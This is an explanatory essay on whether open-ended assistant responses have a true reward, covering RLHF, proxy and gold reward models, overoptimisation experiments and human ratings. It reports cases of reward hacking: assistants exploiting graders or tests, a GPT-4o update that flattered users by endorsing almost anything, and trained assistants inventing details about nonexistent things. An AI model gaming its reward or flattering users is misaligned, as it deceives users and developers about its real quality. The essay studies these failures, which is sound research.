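# Does open-ended assistant behaviour have a true reward to measure against?

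## How assistants are scored, and why the question arises

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation. In part of the training, the model writes a response, a second program gives the response a numerical score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

For a sum or a piece of code, it is fairly clear that the reward should track whether the answer is right or the program runs. But much of what people ask of assistants is open-ended, meaning it has no answer key. They ask for advice, an explanation, or a short story about a bear at the beach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the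 prompts in the paper's data, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

Scores for responses to open-ended requests come from human judgement, usually indirectly, and the people who build them regard them as rough. But a score can only be rough relative to some standard. For a sum, the standard is the correct answer, but for a poem or a piece of advice it is much less obvious what the standard would be, or whether one exists.

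### The training loop

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before it begins, developers train a language model on many examples of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. RLHF then takes three steps.

In the first, raters compare responses. A rater is a person, usually paid, who scores or compares what an assistant writes. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this inference could differ from what the customer had actually wanted.

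Next, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. This is a language model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To turn numbers into predictions, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

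Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training then adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for this prediction is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

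The raters take no part in the last step. The assistant answers a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Judged by the raters' preferences, the method works very well. They preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

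Companies have since added other kinds of training. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer or running a test. Human comparison continues alongside it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models. Anthropic also writes there that the later stages of training aim for behaviour that fits a written constitution, which is a different kind of standard from a rater's choice.

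### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula makes the substantive assumption that each response has a single underlying score, and that these scores determine how often raters choose one response over another. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C about 88% of the time. It also rules out cycles, in which raters usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

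Raters' preferences among poems might form a cycle. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B for its rhymes, 73% prefer B to C for its wit, and 73% prefer C to A for its feeling. A reward model that fitted this data as well as its formula allows would give all three poems the same score and predict an even split for every pair, although the raters had a clear favourite in each. The fitting procedure returns scores for any set of comparisons, including this one, so a reward model's score for a poem is no evidence that the poem had a score before.

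In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Nathan Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The trouble is that one number has to reflect many things. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

Scores also depend on the instructions raters receive. For the training comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Where these priorities conflict, the same response could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers,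 and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

### Proxy, gold and Goodhart's law

A proxy reward is the score that training raises, here the output of the reward model. A gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth when they judge the proxy. These terms owe much to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human judgement and measured smaller ones against it.

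Goodhart's law explains why a proxy needs watching. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

Answer length shows how this can happen to assistants. Suppose that in the comparisons the raters saw, longer answers were usually better because they contained more information. A reward model may learn the simpler rule that longer is better. At first, training against it helps, because the assistant stops giving curt replies. Past some point, the answers get longer but no better, while the proxy reward continues to climb. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or falls. Gao and colleagues mention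 that very long answers, where short ones would have been preferable, were a real problem in their other experiments.

Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does badly on new examples by the same measure it was trained on, so developers can detect the problem by collecting more examples of the same kind. An overoptimised assistant still does well by that measure on new examples, and developers can detect the fault only by using a second measure with a better claim to be right. Without some sort of gold reward, therefore, nobody can say that an assistant has overoptimised.

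To draw a curve of the effect, researchers also need to measure how much they have optimized the model. They use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance, which measures how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. They sample responses from the trained model, calculate how many times more likely each is than it was under the original model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose a model used to end one answer in twenty with a question and now always does, with nothing else changed. Each answer it gives is twenty times as likely as it was, so the KL distance is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on this quantity from the reward, so that training for a high score would not move the assistant too far from the original model.

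Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise against the proxy reward, and it leaves the model unchanged. It generates n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for the best of 4 and 3.2 for the best of 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a distance of around 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to go as far. These distances are only roughly comparable across methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance for the same effect.

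### With an answer key and without one

Asked to multiply 17 by 23, one assistant might set out its steps neatly and confidently but arrive at 381, while another gives only the correct answer, 391. If the reward model prefers the first response, anyone with a calculator can show that the high score was undeserved. Training on checkable problems can still go wrong, and Lambert describes models that exploit the grader or the test program instead of solving the task. But once someone finds such an exploit, there is little doubt that the model's score was undeserved.

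A person whose partner of six years left last week asks an assistant whether to write a letter. One response is warm, says that the urge to write is natural, and suggests waiting a month. Another is brisk and helps draft the letter. If training has raised the warm response's score well above the other's, did it deserve to score that much higher?

One could ask the person tonight or in a year, or ask a therapist or a friend who knows them both. The answers may well differ, and there is no independent way to check which is right. If the person waits a month and feels better, we would still know little about what would have happened with the letter.

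Open-ended requests differ from checkable ones in degree. Advice about a shared lease can contain a false statement about the law, which somebody can look up, and if a request asks for a reply in two paragraphs, a program can count them. Similarly, an answer key to a mathematics problem shows whether the result is right but not whether the explanation was clear. A request is open-ended when such checks miss much of the quality people care about.

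The difficulty extends well beyond letters to former partners. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. The update had done well on the standard tests, and users in a trial had preferred it, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. If those users' preference is the gold reward, the update was an improvement. Hardly anyone now thinks it was, so few people can be treating that preference as the gold reward.

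### Existence, knowledge and cost

To ask for the true reward of the breakup advice is to ask three things, which people easily run together.

- Does a true standard exist? That is, is there a fact about which response is better, apart from what this or that group of raters would say under these or those instructions?
- If it exists, can anyone know what it implies for the two responses in front of them?
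- If someone can know, can they find out cheaply enough to use the result in training or research, where the responses run to tens of thousands?

The technical literature is mostly about cost. Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold reward because labels from people are expensive. They add that the labels may not match what people intend, sometimes for mundane reasons, as when a rater picks a response that only appears to do what was wanted, and sometimes for "more philosophically fraught" ones. OpenAI's article assumes access to the true objective and explicitly sets aside the ways in which human preferences can miss what we really care about. This is reasonable for isolating a statistical effect, but even these caveats presuppose a definite objective that preferences can fail to match.

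The remedy depends largely on which of the three is the obstacle. Money and better tools can deal with cost, but not with ignorance. If raters cannot tell good advice from agreeable advice, ten times as many ratings will give a more precise but equally mistaken result. If no true standard exists, a graph with "gold reward" on its vertical axis may still be worth drawing, but it shows something other than true reward, and whoever draws it should say what that is.

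A true reward may also exist for some comparisons but not others. Lambert gives an example of an overoptimised model that just repeats the word "Javascript". That output is worse than either reply about the letter by any reasonable standard, and this can be true even if nothing determines which of the two replies is better.

Several things could serve as the gold reward. The most convenient is a larger reward model, which laboratory experiments use. Such a model learns from people, so the average rating people would give if the same procedure were repeated endlessly seems to have a better claim. But an average can hide disagreement, which suggests using a vote or some other rule for combining conflicting preferences. Another option is to ask only the person who made the request, provided that person has a settled preference. People also change their minds and overlook errors, so a more considered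 judgement might be preferable, such as the same person's view a year later or an expert's. The limit of this approach is the verdict of an ideal judge, an imagined, unbiased rater with full information, skill and time. Finally, instead of relying on anyone's preferences, a developer could write the standard down as a list of criteria for a good response or a specification of how the assistant should behave.

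## What "gold" means in laboratory experiments

The term "gold reward" comes from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who used it for the score given by a particular reward model and in them treated that score as the true one. The model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on the choices of the InstructGPT raters. Measuring a whole curve of overoptimisation with human raters would have taken a great many ratings, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly.

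### The experiment and its two curves

An assistant wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the responses along the way. Human preferences entered the experiment only through what the gold model had learned from the InstructGPT raters.

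The typical result was overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the rise and fall of the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and set the starting assistant's average score to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how quickly the gold reward climbs at first and β how strongly the curve bends down.

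With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL distance there is 2.5 squared, or 6.25, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 responses per prompt. With 60,000 responses, d is about 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 1.16. It would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take around 200 billion responses. With these numbers, best-of-n would generate a great many unhelpful extra responses before the gold reward fell much.

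The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or a KL distance of about 20. The coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable, but the larger KL distance for reinforcement learning is realistic, since Lambert puts it at roughly ten times that of best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near that point.

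The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward held up under more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

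Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to optimisation leading the assistant to produce kinds of response that were absent from the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random error in the proxy could make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it cannot explain a fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the expected gold reward keeps rising however high the proxy reward gets.

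### What the design settles in advance

For a request such as the one about the letter to a former partner, it is an open question whether a true reward exists, whether anyone can know it, and how much effort it would take to measure. The laboratory design settles all three questions. Every response has a gold score, which anyone with the gold model can compute with almost no effort. The model gives each response a single number, so its rankings can't contain cycles, and it labels the same pair the same way every time.

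Human raters are much less consistent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing summaries of existing texts agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and with the researchers about as often. Agreement would probably be lower for poems and advice, which have no source text to check against.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to bring the laboratory closer to this reality. They repeated the experiment with openly available models, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as gold, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. This is a sensible test of whether a training method can cope with mistakes, but it requires a right label to compare against, which the gold model supplies. Two raters can also disagree without either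 making this kind of mistake, as when one likes a poem for its rhymes and the other prefers its rival for its wit.

Coste and colleagues also explain why experimenters make the gold model much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and the size difference imitates that. This is a reason to think the gold model is hard to copy, but not a reason to think it judges responses well.

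Gao and colleagues write that the main limitation of their experiment is that it cannot capture overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, which won the approval of the people watching. This cannot happen in a laboratory with a gold model, because a response that the gold model scores highly is good by definition.

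They add that the result might not transfer to real raters because reward models are strongly correlated with one another. In their experiment, the gold model and the proxies were all built on the same GPT-3 design. If all of them overrate a confident tone, an assistant that starts to sound more confident will raise both scores, even if a careful reader would see no improvement. If shared faults like this are common, the laboratory curves understate the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, notes that any inference from these curves to deployed assistants is subject to the same caveat, because the "ground truth" was itself a model.

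### Gold models in 2026

Four years on, researchers still work this way, with larger models and more varied choices of gold. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold reward grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learns from. This growth is very slow, since increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. They call this a "real-world annotation setup", although the reward model supplies all the labels, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

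*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a true reward function mirroring human preference exists. The paper proposes a training method that gives less weight to responses on which a small change in the proxy would reverse the direction of training. To test the method, the researchers simulate the true reward with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model for their smaller assistants and with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for the larger ones. Both sets of results appear in one table, so the "true reward" differs between columns.

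Some of the gains are large. With the smallest assistant, the final win rate against human-written summaries was 21% for a standard method and 60% for the new one, according to the gold model. But Ono and colleagues also used the gold win rate to choose the settings for every method they compared. Although the assistants never trained directly on the gold reward, this selection probably inflates the final figures somewhat for all the methods.

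In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used the average score of two public reward models as the gold reward, and wrote that the pair "define true quality". They found that between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward during reinforcement learning was not matched by a rise in gold reward. The gold reward flattened out but hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty they used in training. This milder form of overoptimisation wastes effort without making the assistant much worse by the gold measure.

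The study closest to open-ended requests is Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which uses short stories. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where both stories in a pair answered the same prompt. The more upvoted story counted as the better one, and the gold model picked it 79% of the time on pairs it had not seen. Smaller proxy models were then trained on the gold model's choices, and assistants were trained against the proxies.

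In one run, the proxy wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460 of training, the assistant's proxy rating rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5, while its gold rating fell from 802.8 to 501.5. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, so the gap between two versions of the assistant gives the chance that one beats the other. The two scales are separate, so ratings on one can't be compared with ratings on the other. The 301-point drop on the gold scale means that the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one, whereas on the proxy's scale the later version would win about 72%.

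Raychev and colleagues report a divergence between the proxy and the reference, but state that it is not a finding of decline in human-judged quality, although a reader who had seen only the 2022 curves would conclude that the assistant had become worse. Their caution is justified because they have no human verdicts on the stories their assistants wrote after hundreds of training steps. They know only how well the gold model predicts votes on stories written by people.

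They also found that in one run, 94% of the stories an assistant wrote when its gold rating was highest began with the same line. The gold model compares one story with another, so it can't detect that a hundred stories start alike. Someone reading a single story wouldn't notice either, but someone who asked for a story every evening would notice by the second or third.

### The circularity argument

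One objection is that the laboratory method is circular, because it uses one reward model to show that another cannot be trusted. The objection is strongest when researchers use a gold model to assess the kind of human judgements that such models are trained on. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this with a widely used set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from human raters. They counted how many of eight highly ranked reward models, which they described as idealised evaluators, agreed with each human choice. For just over 25% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight did. The researchers concluded that the human labels were highly unreliable.

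Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A fall in the gold reward shows that an assistant has become worse only if the gold reward tracks true quality on the responses where gold and proxy disagree.
2. In these experiments the gold reward comes from a model whose grasp of quality derives from human choices or votes.
3. The experiments themselves show that models of this kind lose track of what they learned from once the responses are heavily optimised.
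4. So there is no reason to trust the gold reward on heavily optimised responses.
5. So a fall in the gold reward does not show that the assistant has become worse.

The requirement that the gold reward track quality where it matters is hard to dispute, and the description of where gold models come from is accurate. The weak step is inferring from the proxy's failure that the gold model can't be trusted either. A proxy fails under optimisation largely because training favours responses that the proxy overrates. If it overrates flattery, for example, training will teach the assistant to flatter. A gold model without that flaw gives flattering responses no extra credit, even if it is no better a judge overall. It has other errors, but the assistant hasn't been trained to exploit them. An ordinary second judge can therefore reveal that an assistant has exploited the first.

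A learned model can also be more reliable than the individual labels it learned from, because single raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three raters instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Yeh and colleagues found similar evidence when they asked three new annotators to review 160 of the pairs. The more of the committee's eight models that agreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators did too. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog. All eight models disagreed, and they were right unless the rater preferred that reply for its humour.

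The same check also shows that when the better answer depends on who is asking, eight committee votes against a rater's choice are no evidence of a mistake. Yeh and colleagues classed 64% of the pairs on which all eight models and most of the new annotators opposed the original label as plain mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for 2%. Nearly all the rest came from questions of taste, or from people using different criteria or thresholds for a good answer. One such question asked for travel recommendations, and whether shopping or a zoo was the better suggestion depended on the person asking.

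So a gold model can be a useful second judge if it does not share the proxy's faults and still works on the strange responses that optimisation produces. Both conditions are doubtful in practice. The proxies learn from the gold model's labels and often come from the same model family. Every model in the study of short stories, for example, was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges may fall back on preferences inherited from their original models when they judge unfamiliar text. A proxy and a gold model from the same family might then agree because they inherited the same preferences.

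Wang and colleagues used two gold models, whose scores correlate at 0.925. This suggests that both measure something real, but it need not be quality. Suppose each model's score is the sum of three independent parts: true quality, a bias that both models share, and an error of its own. The correlation is then the proportion of the variation that comes from quality and the shared bias together. It would be 0.925 if quality made up 92.5% of the variation and there was no shared bias, but also if quality made up 50% and a shared bias towards neat formatting made up 42.5%. The two models belong to one developer's series, which makes a shared bias more likely. Wang and colleagues also tried judges from other developers, which agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of pairs. This is better evidence, although these judges are also language models assessing the output of language models.

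A gold model's ratings of optimised responses also may not hold under a different judge. Raychev and colleagues compared proxies that reason before giving a verdict with proxies that answer immediately. In most runs, their gold model gave higher ratings to the assistants trained against the proxies that answered immediately. They then had a different and much larger model compare stories from two of these match-ups. The gold ratings implied that the favoured assistants would win roughly 69% of comparisons in one match-up and 82% in the other, but under the new judge they won 17 out of 40 and 25 out of 40. This does not overturn the original result, because there were few comparisons and the judge had different instructions. But the new judge did not confirm the result either, even though both it and the gold model were Qwen3 models.

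There is therefore some reason to trust the gold reward, and the circularity objection does not refute these experiments outright. It does show that a fall in the gold reward is not enough by itself to establish that an assistant has become worse. Someone also has to check the gold model's scores for the optimised responses against something other than a model.

Researchers can sometimes use factual questions to detect failures without a gold model. Wang and colleagues asked their trained assistants about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Assistants trained against one of the proxies invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before reinforcement learning. Those trained against another proxy mostly stopped answering ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% to 98% unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before. The stories and the advice about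 the letter can't be checked this way.

### What a copy can show about its source

A better defence of the laboratory method is that the experiments study copying, which does not require the gold model to be a good judge. A proxy learns to imitate a source of judgements from a limited number of examples. The experimenters then train an assistant against the proxy and check how the source's judgements of the assistant's answers change. Gao and colleagues describe their design in similar terms, with the proxy standing in for whatever process produced the labels, both in the laboratory and in real training.

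The gold reward in these experiments could be worthless as a measure of quality. It could, for example, give stories points for mentioning bears and take points away for every adjective. A small proxy trained on its outputs would learn the rule imperfectly. An assistant trained hard against the proxy would exploit the proxy's errors, and at some point its score under the real rule would probably start to fall. Nobody should want stories written to that rule, but the experiment would still correctly measure how far the assistant could be optimised against the proxy before its real score fell, and how much a larger proxy or more comparisons would help.

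Most of the results above still hold when read this way. The formulas of 2022, the slow growth with the number of comparisons, and the fall from 802.8 to 501.5 all describe how far an assistant can drift from the judge that its proxy imitates. The label on the vertical axis has to change from "true reward" to something like "score given by the model that labelled the data".

Applying the results to real training assumes that human raters resemble a gold model in the relevant ways. The general pattern seems likely to carry over, since the explanation of the fall does not depend on the source being a neural network. The values of α and β are much less likely to carry over, because people disagree with each other, are inconsistent in ways that a fixed model is not, and probably share fewer faults with the proxy than another language model does. A few experiments have used human raters in place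 of a gold model, and these experiments are the proper test of how much carries over.

The defence also means that the experiments no longer test whether the source deserves to be copied. The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to collect fresh labels from the source as training proceeds and build a new proxy from them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, doing this k times over the same total distance raises the final gold reward by βd log k. This corrects the proxy's errors in copying the source, but not any errors in the source itself.

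OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how much this leaves out. If the reward built from users' ratings had predicted those ratings perfectly, a graph that treated the ratings as gold would have shown no overoptimisation, no matter how readily the assistant endorsed what users said.

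## The average human rating as the gold reward

Gold models learn from people, so it seems more direct to use people's ratings as the gold reward. Two raters might score the same response differently, so the natural candidate is the average of many ratings rather than a single one.

### A score that exists by definition

Psychologists already have a theory of such averages. In classical test theory, the standard mathematical treatment of psychological tests, a person's "true score" is the average score they would get over endless repetitions of the same test. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its best-known form in 1968. If X is the score on one occasion, t the true score and E the error, then

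t = expected value of X

E = X − t

Repeatedly testing a real person would spoil the result, because people remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An experimenter asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, makes him forget the question and asks again, many times. If he says yes 70% of the time, his true score is 0.7.

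Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, compares Lord and Novick's definition of the true score with astronomy, where the idea of averaging away errors was already in use. A planet has a position whether or not anyone observes it, so it is an assumption about the world that the errors in repeated observations cancel out. A badly aligned telescope would make that assumption false. Lord and Novick defined the true score as the average, so the errors cancel out by definition and no data could show otherwise. Borsboom concludes that a true score belongs only to the test that defines it, and that it is a mistake to equate it with whatever the test is supposed to measure, such as intelligence.

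The same definition works for an assistant's responses. Suppose researchers fix who rates, under what instructions, with what interface, and when. The expected rating of a response is the average score it would get if this procedure were repeated endlessly. If raters compare two responses instead of scoring them, the equivalent is the proportion of times they would choose one over the other. If each repetition uses a new rater from a large pool, nobody's memory has to be erased between ratings, so researchers can come fairly close to carrying out the imagined series.

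Once the rating procedure is fixed, a true standard exists in one sense, even for a poem or for advice about a letter to a former partner. But each procedure has its own expected rating, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### What more ratings can fix

Suppose raters score the brisk reply about the letter from 0 to 100, with an expected rating of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 for single ratings. The average of n ratings then has a standard error of 20/√n, which is 4 for 25 ratings and 1 for 400. The average will usually fall between 52 and 68 with 25 ratings, and between 58 and 62 with 400.

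Now suppose the researchers rewrite the instructions to ask raters to consider how the person will feel in a month, and the expected rating rises from 60 to 65. Collecting 40,000 ratings under the new instructions instead of 400 tends to bring the average closer to 65, so it doesn't remove the 5-point shift. In classical test theory, each number is the true score for its own procedure, so the theory gives no grounds for calling 60 right and 65 wrong.

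A change in ratings matters for training mainly when some responses gain more than others, because training depends on which responses score higher. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives a small example. One group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group scored the same responses after checking them for a list of errors, such as repetition and false statements. The first group rated the model Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the second rated MPT higher, by 3.77 to 3.66. MPT made fewer errors of most kinds, so the checklist probably led raters to give those errors more weight. The differences are small and may partly be chance, but the second group's scores also tracked almost every kind of error more closely.

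### Overoptimisation measured with people

Few researchers have measured overoptimisation against human ratings. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, attribute this to the cost. Two of the experiments that did use human raters are especially informative.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers set out to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Their own opinion was therefore the gold standard, and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In an earlier project by several of the same people, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

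This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. On one set of comparisons, raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters probably predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparison. Discussion may have alerted people to things they had missed, or it may just have led them to give way. Either way, a procedure that includes discussion may well produce different expected ratings from one that doesn't.

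To study overoptimisation, the researchers trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some very heavily. Raters compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues later measured with a gold model therefore also occurs when people judge the output.

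Summaries are a fairly easy case, however. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships, but the raters only had to judge how well a summary conveyed a post they could read, not decide what the poster should do. The researchers warn that their labels would probably be the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used more open-ended requests, such as one for help with handwriting and another for toys that encourage imaginative play. They compared three sources of judgement:

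- a group of 16 crowdworkers;
- a pool of 13 simulated raters, made by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways, with 25% of the verdicts reversed at random in the training data;
- GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt.

For each source, they trained a proxy on its comparisons and optimised an assistant against the proxy. They then used the same source, without the random reversals, to judge how often the assistant's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

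This win rate rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the varied pool, but it did not fall with the single GPT-4 rater. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that best-of-1024 was much better than reinforcement learning, whereas the crowdworkers preferred the results of reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did, roughly two-thirds of the time. A simulated rater can therefore match people well on single comparisons and still mislead researchers about the effects of optimisation.

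Human verdicts were much less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human verdict went against the group's majority 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the variability of human raters partly explains the fall, because it produces a worse proxy.

As noted earlier, independent random errors in a proxy's scores for individual responses slow the rise of the gold reward but cannot make it fall. Random errors in the training comparisons are different because they can teach the proxy a false rule. If the reversed verdicts happen to favour responses with lists, the proxy may overrate lists everywhere, and the assistant will learn to write more of them.

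Reversing 25% of verdicts at random does not change which response in a pair wins on average. A response that won 80% of comparisons now wins 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and an even split stays even. But in a best-of-n test, the win rate fell only when the training data included the reversals. How far an assistant can safely be optimised therefore depends on how noisy the proxy's training data was, as well as on what the raters prefer.

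The evidence that variability causes the fall in human ratings is suggestive at best. Using 13 different raters did not produce a fall without the random reversals, which had most of the effect. Dubois and colleagues also chose 25% because it was the lowest figure they tried that produced a fall, so some of the resemblance to the human curve is by design. Human disagreement is also not all random, since people differ in taste. A more direct test would train one proxy on single human verdicts and another on the majority verdicts of several people, then check whether the second withstands more optimisation.

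### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, October 2026) proposes a way to predict the human gain before any optimisation. It defines the gold reward as "a held-out human aggregate, not an unobserved latent truth". In some of its tests, the proxy is one rater's scores and the gold reward is the average of the other raters' scores. In others, the proxy is a model.

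The method, called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), starts with a set of responses and gradually gives more weight to those with a high proxy reward. If d is the KL distance between the new weights and the old, the average human rating rises by approximately

gain = A√d + Bd

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold, times the standard deviation of the gold scores. B corrects for curvature, and when A is positive, a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Researchers can estimate both from a modest number of responses that several people have rated. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1 point, A is about 0.71. If B is −0.3, the forecast at d = 0.1 is 0.71 × 0.316 − 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.19 points.

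In this formula d is the KL distance, whereas in the formulas of Gao and colleagues it is the square root of that distance. In their notation the forecast would be Ad + Bd², which has the same shape as their curve for best-of-n. But the PACE formula is an approximation for small distances, and Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL distance of 0.10, so a peak calculated from A and B can't be relied on to show where the human rating would start to fall. Gao and colleagues went to a KL distance of about 10, and even best-of-2, the gentlest form of best-of-n, has one of about 0.19.

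The method works well within its narrow range. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the responses and tested the forecast on the rest. At a distance of 0.10, the average error was about 8% of the average gain for news summaries, 10% for translations and 4% for short stories. The error for summaries was 17% when GPT-4o's scores served as the proxy.

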